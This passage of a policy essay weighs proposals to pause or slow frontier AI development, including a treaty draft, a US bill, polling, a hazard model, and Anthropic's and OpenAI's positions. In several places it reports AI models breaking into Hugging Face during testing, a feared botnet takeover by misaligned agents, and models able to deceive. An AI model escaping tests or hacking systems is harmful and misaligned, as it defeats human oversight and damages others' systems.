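These threats might well stop a small country. They would be much less convincing against the United States or China, either of which could withdraw with its data centres intact and resume training at once. Scher and colleagues considered a stricter treaty that would decommission the chips and the factories, so that a country that withdrew might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose the milder one so that people could keep using AI, and they are optimistic that good verification and firm resolve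 to enforce the rules would be enough. That may be true for most countries, but it is hard to see who would enforce the treaty against a nuclear superpower.

### Why the limits would weaken

A fixed limit on computation gets weaker as researchers find better training methods. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. The table shows what would happen if that continued after the treaty began.

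| Years of further progress | Operations needed to match a 10^24 run at the start | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 80 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 3 days |

After a little over four years, anyone could train a model as good as the best the treaty originally allowed, without permission. The coalition could keep lowering the limits, but it would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong anyway. They therefore propose restricting research, though they concede that this is normally a bad idea.

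The restriction would not have to work perfectly. If it slowed the yearly improvement in methods from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.5, the hundredfold gap between the two limits would last about 11 years. But for the gap to last 30 years, methods would have to improve by less than about 17% a year, which would require stopping nearly all of the research.

Progress can also come in jumps. The Transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years' progress at the usual rate, and another such discovery could come with little warning. All today's leading models use deep learning, and a different approach might need far less computation. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would fail if such an approach succeeded. They would extend the research ban to any alternative that looks promising, but somebody would have to recognise it in time,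 and a small team using ordinary computers would be hard to detect.

Governments have hidden much larger projects. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for years after it signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. That treaty had no inspectors, so a moratorium with inspections and interviews might be better at detecting violations. But a Chinese researcher who exposed a secret state laboratory would face far worse than Coxon did for criticising Anthropic.

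The limits are also hard to set, because nobody knows how much computation it takes to make a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues propose low limits that the coalition could change. Low limits would prohibit many harmless models, but they consider that better than learning where the dangerous level is by exceeding it.

They thought their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it in late 2025, but it looks weaker a year later. On the trend they describe, matching DeepSeek-R1 would now take less than half the upper limit. They also warn that once existing models can do much of the research that produces better ones, controlling training will not be enough, and governments would have to control how people use existing models too. Frontier companies are spending heavily on automating this research, which would also make interviews with human researchers less informative.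 A treaty signed in 2027 would therefore probably need more intrusive rules than the 2025 draft.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

In September 2026, Senator Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, introduced a bill to halt AI development in the United States. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence.

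*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill by its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause in advanced AI development. The pause would last until a new federal department had rules and a system for reviewing models. Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". The government would also have to seek international agreements against superintelligence. Developers would have to submit plans to the department before building a system and get its approval before releasing one, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would also ban systems with certain warning signs, such as the ability to deceive people, modify themselves or help design weapons of mass destruction.

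Unlike the draft treaty, the bill bans systems based on what they can do. Its definition of superintelligence covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, a much lower bar than the word usually implies. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company's new Astra model might be powerful enough to count as AGI. The permanent ban could therefore cover a product already on sale, and many existing models can deceive people. Counting operations avoids arguments over what a system can do, although the count is only a rough guide to danger.

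According to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), the bill had little chance of passing a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. It will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. President Trump told the United Nations in September that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI. Overriding his veto would take two thirds of both houses, and ratifying a treaty would take two thirds of the Senate. A moratorium before his term ends in January 2029 therefore almost certainly depends on him changing his mind.

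Some employees of AI companies support the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path and would welcome a ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach". Three weeks earlier he had called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi.

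### What Americans tell pollsters

Support for a halt depends heavily on which alternatives the poll question offers. In early September, Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the proposal to pause advanced AI development temporarily and prohibit superintelligence permanently. Common Dreams reports that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it. Among Republicans, 63% supported it.

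Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave American adults four options for what the country's AI companies should do. Thirty percent chose to stop developing powerful systems "until their safety can be evaluated", while 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

These results are compatible. Someone whose first choice is to slow down may still prefer a pause to no change, and the Data for Progress question offered only a choice between the bill and nothing. When voters chose between policies in a June poll for the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), mandatory safety and security standards beat every alternative. A pause probably has majority support without being most people's first choice.

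The public also seems to worry less than Trump about losing a race. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, Associated Press, 2026) describes a survey of 2,140 adults in late September, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Of those surveyed, 64% thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

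None of these polls measures how many people would change their vote over AI. People also worry for different reasons. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own. Scher and colleagues expect some people to support a halt because of unemployment or misuse. That would enlarge the coalition, but its members might want to lift the halt at different times. The treaty also needs China, and American polls don't measure support there.

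### Three meanings of "it won't happen"

An alignment researcher who says a moratorium won't happen may mean only that campaigning for one is a poor use of their own time, as it was for Ana. They may mean it is a poor use of anyone's time, because the odds are too low to justify the money and attention. Or they may also think a moratorium would be bad if governments adopted it.

To separate these views, suppose the draft treaty is one vote short in the Senate and the researcher has that vote. They should vote yes if their only objection was that the campaign was a waste of time, and no only if they think the treaty would do harm.

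A low chance of success can still justify opposing a campaign for a moratorium. If a failed attempt would leave people in more danger, a donor might refuse to fund the campaign and a researcher might advise colleagues not to join it. But neither would have any reason to tell a journalist that the treaty itself is a mistake.

A moratorium could have serious drawbacks. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up useful AI and the American lead, and that inspections could leak secrets. Governments could also abuse the power to track chips and researchers. To this last objection, they reply that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. This is a good answer to someone like Amodei, who thinks alignment is achievable, but it is odd for MIRI to rely on it, since MIRI expects that nobody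 would control a superintelligence built with present methods.

A better objection is that some countries might cheat, and a secret project might reach superintelligence first while honest countries had stopped. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders could one day have to choose between tolerating that danger and abandoning the treaty. However, a secret project would have far fewer chips than today's frontier companies, and it could not copy what rivals published. The treaty could therefore still delay superintelligence by years, even if some countries broke it.

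Casar said that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. This objection applies to his bill but not to a treaty that also binds China. Some company heads have said they would slow down or stop if others did. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes Amodei as saying in February 2026 that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow development if other countries did too. It also reports that in January, Hassabis said he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too.

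### Does predicting failure help cause it?

If everyone shares Hassabis's attitude, everyone waits for the others. Supporters of a moratorium can therefore argue that respected researchers who call it hopeless help to make it so. Legislators are reluctant to spend effort on a bill that experts have dismissed, and other researchers who might have supported it keep quiet.

This argument is right in some circumstances. In the middle range of the model by Roussel and colleagues, where each state does best by copying its rival, a convincing prediction that China would cheat could be enough to make the United States race. But Trump's public statements suggest he would race whatever anyone predicted, so pessimistic researchers probably deserve little of the blame for his policy. They could have more influence on the Democrats who are now choosing their policies for 2028.

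Even a small influence would matter. In the illustrative numbers used earlier, the risk of extinction is 8% under a moratorium and 23% after a failed attempt, so success is better by 13 percentage points after subtracting the harm from delay. If a famous researcher's pessimism reduced the chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point, it would add 0.013 points to the risk of extinction, which is equivalent to about a million deaths by Gowers's way of counting.

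But the researcher may also have influence over smaller measures, and could lose it by endorsing a moratorium that is unlikely to pass. Suppose that a law requiring safety tests would cut the risk by one point. Endorsing the moratorium would raise its chance of passing by a tenth of a point, but this would be worthwhile only if it lowered the testing law's chance by less than 1.3 points. The loss could easily be larger if legislators stopped listening to anyone who endorsed a ban. Steinhauser may have had something like this in mind when he declined to endorse the bill.

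The size of the smaller gain matters. Two other members of Congress introduced a much weaker bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act. According to Common Dreams, it would have a federal agency publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely. Losing influence over a bill like that would be a small sacrifice, unlike losing the chance to make independent testing compulsory.

It is also unclear how often supporting a ban reduces a person's influence. In the weeks after Sanders announced his bill, Governor Wes Moore of Maryland published a plan to regulate AI, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered faster work on a law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies. The call for a ban evidently didn't stop politicians from making milder proposals. It may even have made those proposals look more reasonable, but Coxon's resignation and the AI break-ins were in the news at the same time,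 so the governors' actions can't be attributed to Sanders's bill.

Researchers who think a moratorium has a 2% chance of success shouldn't claim better odds in the hope of raising them, because that would mislead people who are deciding where to put their effort. But they can say that they expect it to fail and would support it anyway. Scher and colleagues do this when they write that their proposed agreement "is not going to be implemented tomorrow". If Hassabis and others like him heard this more often, they would at least know how many people would support a moratorium if others did.

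Work towards a moratorium also overlaps with work towards smaller gains. Scher and colleagues propose reaching the full treaty in stages, starting with transparency and measures to build trust between governments. A reliable way to check what a data centre is doing would help enforce either a moratorium or an agreement that only slowed AI development, since both would need inspectors.

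## Is a pause worth more later than now?

Some people who oppose a moratorium today would support one later. They think a pause can last only a limited time, because rivals catch up, investors leave and voters lose patience, so they want it to happen when researchers can do the most with it.

### Option value

Option value is what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more. It is usually a reason to wait before doing something irreversible. Extinction is irreversible, whereas a society that delays building superintelligence can still build it later. But a ban might also be irreversible in practice, so both sides can appeal to option value.

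Suppose superintelligence has an 80% chance of going well, worth 100, and a 20% chance of killing everyone, worth 0. Building it now is then worth 80 on average. Suppose also that if governments paused instead, researchers would find out for certain whether it was safe, and people would build it only if it was. The table ignores the harm from delay itself. Its last column gives the chance of the pause becoming permanent at which pausing and building now are equally good.

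| Value of a world that never builds it | Value of building now | Value of pausing, then deciding | Chance of a permanent halt that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 96 | None: even a certain permanent halt is no worse |
| 50 | 80 | 90 | 25% |
| 10 | 80 | 82 | 3% |

Someone who thinks life without superintelligence would be fairly good gains a lot from the pause and can tolerate a substantial risk that it never ends. Wolajacy, who writes that "if no one builds it, everyone dies", is closer to the bottom row. People with this view gain little from finding out that superintelligence is unsafe, because going without it is nearly as bad, and even a small chance of a permanent halt would put them off. Two people can therefore agree on the danger and on what we would learn from a pause, but disagree about pausing because they value life without superintelligence differently.

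Real research would rarely give a certain answer. If researchers learned nothing, the pause would have no option value, so that value depends largely on what they could learn and when.

### Were the models of 2023 too weak to study?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that pausing "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could have made good use of the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of much deception or hacking. He compares studying alignment risks in them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn an enormous amount from today's models, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

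He is at least right that researchers need something to study. Before OpenAI built GPT-3 in 2020, people who worried about alignment had no general AI system to experiment on and mostly did theory. But Holden Karnofsky, who was then at the foundation Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, thought in 2023 that researchers could already learn a huge amount from the best models. Karnofsky put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI above 10%, and wrote that if it were up to him, the world would pause.

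Some uses of the time would not have depended on the models. For example, governments could have worked on ways to check what a data centre is training. But a six-month halt in 2023 would have helped much less if companies had kept buying chips and then caught up, perhaps reaching today's models at almost the same date.

Whoever was right about 2023, this argument no longer counts against a pause, because Amodei thinks the models are now worth studying. He still rejects a pause for the other reasons given earlier.

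*Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes a fallback plan that would wait even longer to pause. If governments can't agree on a global pause, the leading companies that take alignment seriously would pause together for as long as their lead lasted, perhaps two months or six. They would do so at the last possible moment, so that they could use models on the brink of superintelligence for alignment research. Alexander admits the plan is dangerous.

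This is a good reason for a company with a six-month lead not to use it up too soon, but not for putting off a treaty, because a halt that bound every rival would not use up anyone's lead. Alexander's first choice is a global pause, which he hopes would last decades. Bostrom also has short pauses in mind when he advises pausing late, and he assumes that safety research will become much faster once AGI exists.

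Waiting for the last moment also requires people to recognise it. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) thinks superintelligence could arrive by early 2028 if nobody slows development. If the leading company doesn't solve alignment along the way, he thinks avoiding catastrophe will often require a pause or drastic slowdown within 6 to 12 months. Governments would need at least that long to negotiate and pass most laws. On his forecast, someone who wants a moratorium in late 2027 should already be campaigning for it.

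### Overhang

Overhang is unused computing power or know-how that builds up during a pause and allows a sudden jump when the pause ends. Suppose a law stops large training runs, but companies keep buying chips and researchers keep improving their methods. When the law expires, a company can train a much larger model without first building the ones in between. The computing power used for training has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. If the available supply kept growing at that rate, a one-year halt could end in a fourfold jump and a two-year halt in a sixteenfold one. People would have less time to find faults in each new model before the next arrived.

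In 2023, Karnofsky feared that a campaign for a full pause would instead produce one that stopped large training runs but not chip production or the development of better methods, or that applied in only some countries. Careful people might obey the rules while others raced ahead. Progress on capabilities would then be even further ahead of progress on protection than if nobody had paused.

He didn't think every partial pause would be harmful, though. He guessed that an American law against training runs larger than those behind the best existing models would probably be good, even with weak enforcement and no limits on chips, because it would show other countries that the United States took the danger seriously. He opposed a pause by executive order, with spotty enforcement, that the next president would probably cancel. He had very low confidence in these judgements.

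The LessWrong contributor yams thinks the overhang argument has become almost indefensible, because AI progress itself has greatly sped up chip production (*yams's shortform*). Companies that couldn't train better models would have less reason to order chips and build power plants. This seems right for a long halt, but during a short one, the factories and data centres already under construction would probably still open. A treaty that tracked chips, like MIRI's draft, would at least let governments measure the overhang and restrict it.

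### A model that favours pausing early

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a company during the period from the full automation of software engineering until AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project's scenario, as they do in Gan's model of the race.

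The hazard is the rate per month at which catastrophe strikes if it has not happened yet. In the model it is

[h + k × v] × e^(−S)

where v is the speed at which capability increases. The letter h stands for the danger of having a model of the current capability in use for a month, which Gan calls state hazard. The letter k stands for the danger of advancing to a stronger, untried model, measured per unit of capability gained. This is step hazard. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding 0.69 to it halves the hazard. If the hazards over the whole period add up to H, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A 75% chance corresponds to an H of 1.386.

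Slower development means more months with each model, which increases the total state hazard. The total step hazard stays the same because the company still takes the same steps. A slowdown can therefore increase the overall risk if nobody learns anything from it.

Gan calculates the effect of a 12-month pause in that extreme case, where safety research achieves nothing. If the pause comes at the start, the company spends an extra year with a fairly weak model, whose state hazard is 0.00235 a month, and this adds 0.0282 to H. Meanwhile the company's computing power quadruples. This overhang is usually a reason not to pause, but here it is the only reason the pause helps. It lets the company get through the later and much more dangerous levels faster, which subtracts 0.201 from H. Overall, H falls by 0.173, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 70%.

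During a later pause, the company waits with a more dangerous model. Under Gan's formulas, the current model at month 12.8 is more than nine times as dangerous per month as the first one. Waiting a year with that model adds about 0.27 to H, which cancels the reduction from faster development afterwards, so a pause that starts any later raises the risk.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that computing power keeps growing during the pause. If it stopped growing, the company would gain no speed, and a pause at the start in which nothing was learned would raise the chance of catastrophe to just under 76%.

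They also depend on how speed affects danger. The model treats a step as equally dangerous whether the company takes it quickly or slowly. If doubling the speed also doubled the danger of each step, the rush after the pause would add about 0.29 to H, and the chance of catastrophe would rise to about 78%. Gan acknowledges that faster catch-up could add risk in that case, which is what people who worry about overhang usually mean.

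An early pause also looks good because the danger starts low and rises steeply, with three quarters of it falling in the last three months. If the first models were already very dangerous, an early pause would be much worse.

When safety research does work, another month of pausing early on is worth

m × A − w

where m is the safety knowledge gained in a month, A is all the hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard of waiting. At the start, with the company's usual effort on safety, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. Later there is less hazard ahead for new knowledge to reduce, and waiting is more dangerous. The value becomes negative at month 15.9.

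People who favour a later pause would object that stronger models teach researchers more, and that lessons from weak models may not carry over. Gan tests both possibilities. In the next table, the company pauses for a year, moves its capability researchers' computing power to safety work, and then resumes at its original speed.

| Productivity of safety research at the end, compared with the start | Share of early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to start | Fall in risk from pausing at once | Fall in risk from the best start |
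|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Same | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Waiting makes a noticeable difference only if both possibilities hold, and it then gains about three points. A company that paused immediately would still get most of the benefit. But productivity might more than triple, and Alexander's plan makes the most sense if it does.

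"Early" in this model is measured from the point when AI has fully automated software engineering, which was a long way off in 2023 and may be close now. So the model is compatible with Amodei's view of a pause in 2023, but it counts against waiting much beyond full automation.

The biggest uncertainty is how much safety research achieves, which nobody has measured. Gan assumes that a month of it at the usual level of effort removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Gan chose this figure to match the AI Futures Project's judgement that strict safety checks would cut the risk from 75% to about 40%.

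Suppose a regulator wants to keep the hazard below about 5% a month without delaying any advance by more than a year. Safety research would have to cut the final model's hazard by a factor of 57, which is 5.8 halvings. Each halving takes 2.9 months with all the company's computers on safety work, so the research would take at least 17.2 months. The company has 30 months, the original 18 plus the year's delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both limits.

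Gan finds one that works at 69%. The company puts all its computing power into safety for a year. It then develops its models at the original speed, which by that time takes only an eighth of its computing power, and puts the rest into safety. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8%. But customers get no service for 30 months, and it is hard to imagine a company choosing that unless the law made its rivals do the same.

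### Would a halt ever end?

Barnett argued in 2023 that a pause might never end. He gave a 10% to 50% chance that governments would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed end date. A temporary halt could turn into such a ban because nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is safe, especially if it might be hiding its intentions. The overhang would also grow every year, making governments more afraid to end the halt. He pointed to Germany, where a three-month nuclear moratorium after the Fukushima accident in 2011 became part of a complete phase-out. In the United States, nuclear capacity has hardly grown since 1990 even though new plants are legal.

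Wolajacy fears how investors, rather than governments, would react to a pause. On this account, only the falling price of computing and the growth of investment drive AI forward. A pause would probably bring an "AI winter", a long slump in funding, and leave only the falling price of computing to drive progress.

But that force is strong. The price of computing has halved roughly every two or three years since 1945. If it halves every two and a half years, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $4 million in 20 years, even without better methods. A slump might delay superintelligence by decades, which would be terrible for many people now alive, but it would not prevent superintelligence permanently. To do that, governments would have to enforce a ban more and more strictly as training became cheaper. Barnett argued that this would probably take something like a world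 government with intrusive surveillance. He meant this as a further objection to a long halt, but the difficulty of such enforcement also makes a permanent halt less likely.

The fear of a slump is also hard to combine with the fear of overhang. If investors leave, companies stop buying chips, and there is little unused computing power to cause a jump. Chips pile up only if somebody is still paying for them, and that buyer is presumably eager to restart. Both fears are reasonable, but an opponent of a moratorium can't treat both outcomes as likely results of the same pause.

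Grace doubts that people would forget such a valuable technology. She compares those who fear a permanent halt to someone on fire who doesn't want the fire put out in case they can never get warm again. She also wonders why people today would accept huge risks just to keep the decision out of their successors' hands.

Nobody forgot about nuclear power either, so remembering a technology isn't always enough to bring it back. But other sources of electricity can replace a reactor. Nothing obvious would replace a superintelligence that could cure ageing, so people would press governments much harder to lift the ban. It would also be hard to stop every country from breaking the ban. Grace's point about successors is stronger. They would know more than we do, and if they still refused to build superintelligence, they might have good reasons, and the people with the best complaint would be those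 who died while waiting.

### Promising to stop later

People who say "not yet" to a pause can make a conditional commitment, which is a promise to stop if a stated danger sign appears or a stated safeguard is missing. Karnofsky supported such promises in 2023 because people who disagreed about the danger could all accept them. Someone who thought the danger was remote could agree to stop under conditions they never expected to see.

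Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the best-known example. Anthropic made the promise to pause in September 2023 and retained it in the first big revision a year later. *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* describes that version as "more flexible and nuanced", but the revision still committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. After two smaller updates in 2025, version 3.0 dropped the promise on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions by 8 July.

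Anthropic's reasons were mostly about its rivals. It wrote in the new policy that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones could no longer study safety at the frontier. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

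Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made the promise, defended the change. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he expected some people to be upset by the move away from "binding ourselves to the mast", as Ulysses did to stop himself steering towards the Sirens. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky now thinks the specific commitments were a mistake and prefers aspirational goals.

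However, Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, and it foresaw the problem and reserved the right to change its mind. Some people outside the company understood the promise differently. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls that, in almost every conversation on the subject, Anthropic's employees called the policy an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Yudkowsky said he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in it. A reader of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reasonably asked where he had said beforehand that the promise was empty.

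Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals. One was to build an internal system that finds ways around the company's safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders Anthropic pays to do so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026, nearly three months early. Another goal, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), is a policy on the speed of AI development. Goals like these are useful, but they are easier to keep than a promise to stop because a company can meet them and keep competing.

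A company that has promised to stop under a certain condition has to do so when stopping is hardest. It has a powerful new model almost ready, its rivals are close behind, and its safeguards are late. The people in charge may not be the ones who made the promise, and they have to decide whether the condition has been met. Irving therefore doubts that conditional pauses are easier to get from companies than immediate ones. A company would have to act on ambiguous evidence, including guesses about what its rivals will do, and he thinks companies seldom do that.

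In Irving's version of a unilateral pause, the company stops first and resumes if others don't follow. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, proposes something similar for the United States, which would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Under either plan, unclear evidence about rivals' intentions would tend to prolong the pause instead of preventing it. But a company or country that regretted stopping could still be too quick to decide that its rivals had refused.

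Anthropic's reversal is strong evidence against relying on a company to stop alone, at great expense, because it once said it would. It is much weaker evidence against a conditional law, since a law that bound every developer would remove the reason Anthropic gave for changing its mind. Companies do sometimes hold back without such a promise. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that safety measures could keep up. But the pause didn't cover training, and Anthropic can end it at any time.

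Anyone who opposes a moratorium now but would support one later should be able to say what sign they are waiting for and who would then enforce the halt. Governments could pass a law now that would take effect only when models reached a stated level of ability. Someone who sincerely wants to wait might object to the level in a particular bill, but they have little reason to oppose this kind of law.

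## What do those who reject a moratorium want instead?

Amodei's answer changed twice in 2026. In June he asked for government tests that could block the release of a dangerous model. In September he asked the whole industry to slow down, although in January he had called even substantial slowing untenable. On 30 November he outlined a law that would combine testing with a slowdown, and the same day OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how capable AI may become. Under all these plans, companies could keep training better models, at least up to a limit.

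### From testing to slowing down

Until early 2026, Anthropic mostly asked governments for transparency rules, and it supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that make developers disclose more about their safety work. As Amodei explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, nobody could tell in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the dangers would take, so stricter rules might have missed them. The hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model persuaded him that it was time for stricter rules.

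Amodei's June proposal would regulate frontier models like aircraft. A qualified outside body would have to test any model trained with more than a set amount of computation for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. Amodei added that the most powerful systems might soon be more like nuclear material, which could call for harsher measures, but he said, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves."

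Three months later, Amodei wanted to go further, and he gave two reasons in his essay of 12 September. Progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building the next AI. And in July, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

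The break-in also showed a weakness in the June plan. It happened during a test, and a power to block releases does not stop models from escaping during testing.

Altman, Hassabis, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed the September essay within hours, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed, and Washington called the idea a hoax. The other companies may have been more prepared for the idea than their quick replies suggest. Six days before the essay, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution" and said he expected AI labs to slow down voluntarily, as Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026) reports. But slowing down is easy to endorse in general terms. Altman backed independent auditors and shared standards while saying that pacing does not mean stopping innovation,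 according to Kanchwala, in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

The White House accord followed at the end of September. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes the accord's four layers of oversight, including internal controls, internal and external audits, and scrutiny by company boards. The accord is voluntary, though the White House was considering giving it legal force. Huang had rejected the call to slow down, but Nvidia could still sign the accord because it doesn't include a slowdown.

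### Amodei's outline of a law

The law Amodei outlined in November would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. Unlike the June plan, the law would let the government block training and internal use as well as releases. It would also require embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and safety and security that keep up with capabilities.

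Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. He would also keep companies liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they obeyed every rule. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with him on both points.

**Embedded evaluators** would work inside an AI company and could come from organisations such as METR, which evaluates frontier models. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trains its models and the finished products. Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since government supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Without evaluators, outsiders would have to take a company's word that it had slowed down, though the evaluators would not slow anything down themselves. Anthropic has begun working with some.

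One alternative is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. He is presumably referring to competition law, since rivals who agree to hold back a product can look like a cartel.

**Talks with China.** The United States and its allies would seek agreement with authoritarian governments as far as possible, while taking seriously how hard compliance is to check. They would also keep restricting chip exports. These aims conflict, because the restrictions are meant to extend an American lead that China then has less reason to help preserve. But the restrictions could also give the United States and its allies something to bargain with.

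Amodei proposes a speed limit. After a company trained a significantly more capable model, it would have to wait before using that model to improve future ones. He suggests 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially. He wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. The wait would give people time to examine each model before it helped create the next.

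The speed limit would be hard to define. A company might train a series of models, each slightly better than the last, and argue that none was significantly more capable. Anthropic's version allows safety and security work during the wait, so evaluators would also have to distinguish that work from capabilities research. This would be difficult because the same experiment can serve both.

**Capability thresholds.** The last part of the outline would block companies from training or deploying a model that reached a stated level of ability unless safety and security had improved correspondingly. How strict this would be depends on what counts as enough improvement.

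Of the safety measures Anthropic has asked for in the United States, only transparency rules have become law, and only in some states. The table shows the status of these measures in early December 2026.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Under way, voluntary |
| Controls, audits and board oversight at six companies | Agreed in the White House accord, with no legal force |
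| 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to improve future ones | Promised, as an experiment |
| Delay of at least six weeks to Anthropic's next large training run | Under way until January or later |
| US–China talks and a channel for reporting incidents | Agreed by both governments, with no limit on development |
| Shared speed limits among companies in democracies | Proposed |
| 60-to-90-day wait for every frontier company | Proposed |
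| Government power to block training, internal use and release | Proposed |
| Agreed limits on capability | Proposed |

Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, in addition to dozens who had already moved, according to Parekh. They include some of its most senior capability researchers. If they stay there, the move could matter more than the 14-day wait.

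### Why Amodei still rejects a pause

The November essay calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei gives only one reason that has much to do with feasibility, the fear that authoritarian states would build AI first, and it assumes that China would not join a halt.

He also cites the benefits of AI, but these count against anything that delays AI, including his own speed limit. His belief that people can build AI safely is an odd objection to a temporary pause. If safe AI is possible but nobody has yet worked out how to build it, we should expect a pause to end one day, which makes pausing more attractive.

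Amodei's promise that "we would stop" if the company lost that belief means Anthropic would carry on until it became convinced that nobody could build AI safely. Under a moratorium with conditions, it would stop until someone had shown that AI could be built safely. A developer who was unsure could therefore continue under Amodei's rule but not under the moratorium, and Hubinger says Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

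### OpenAI's limits on capability

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman argue that keeping people in control is a reason both to build AI and to limit how far it surpasses them. They want the leading companies to agree on limits that change over time. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before it passed each limit. The limits could loosen as alignment and security improved and as people became more capable.

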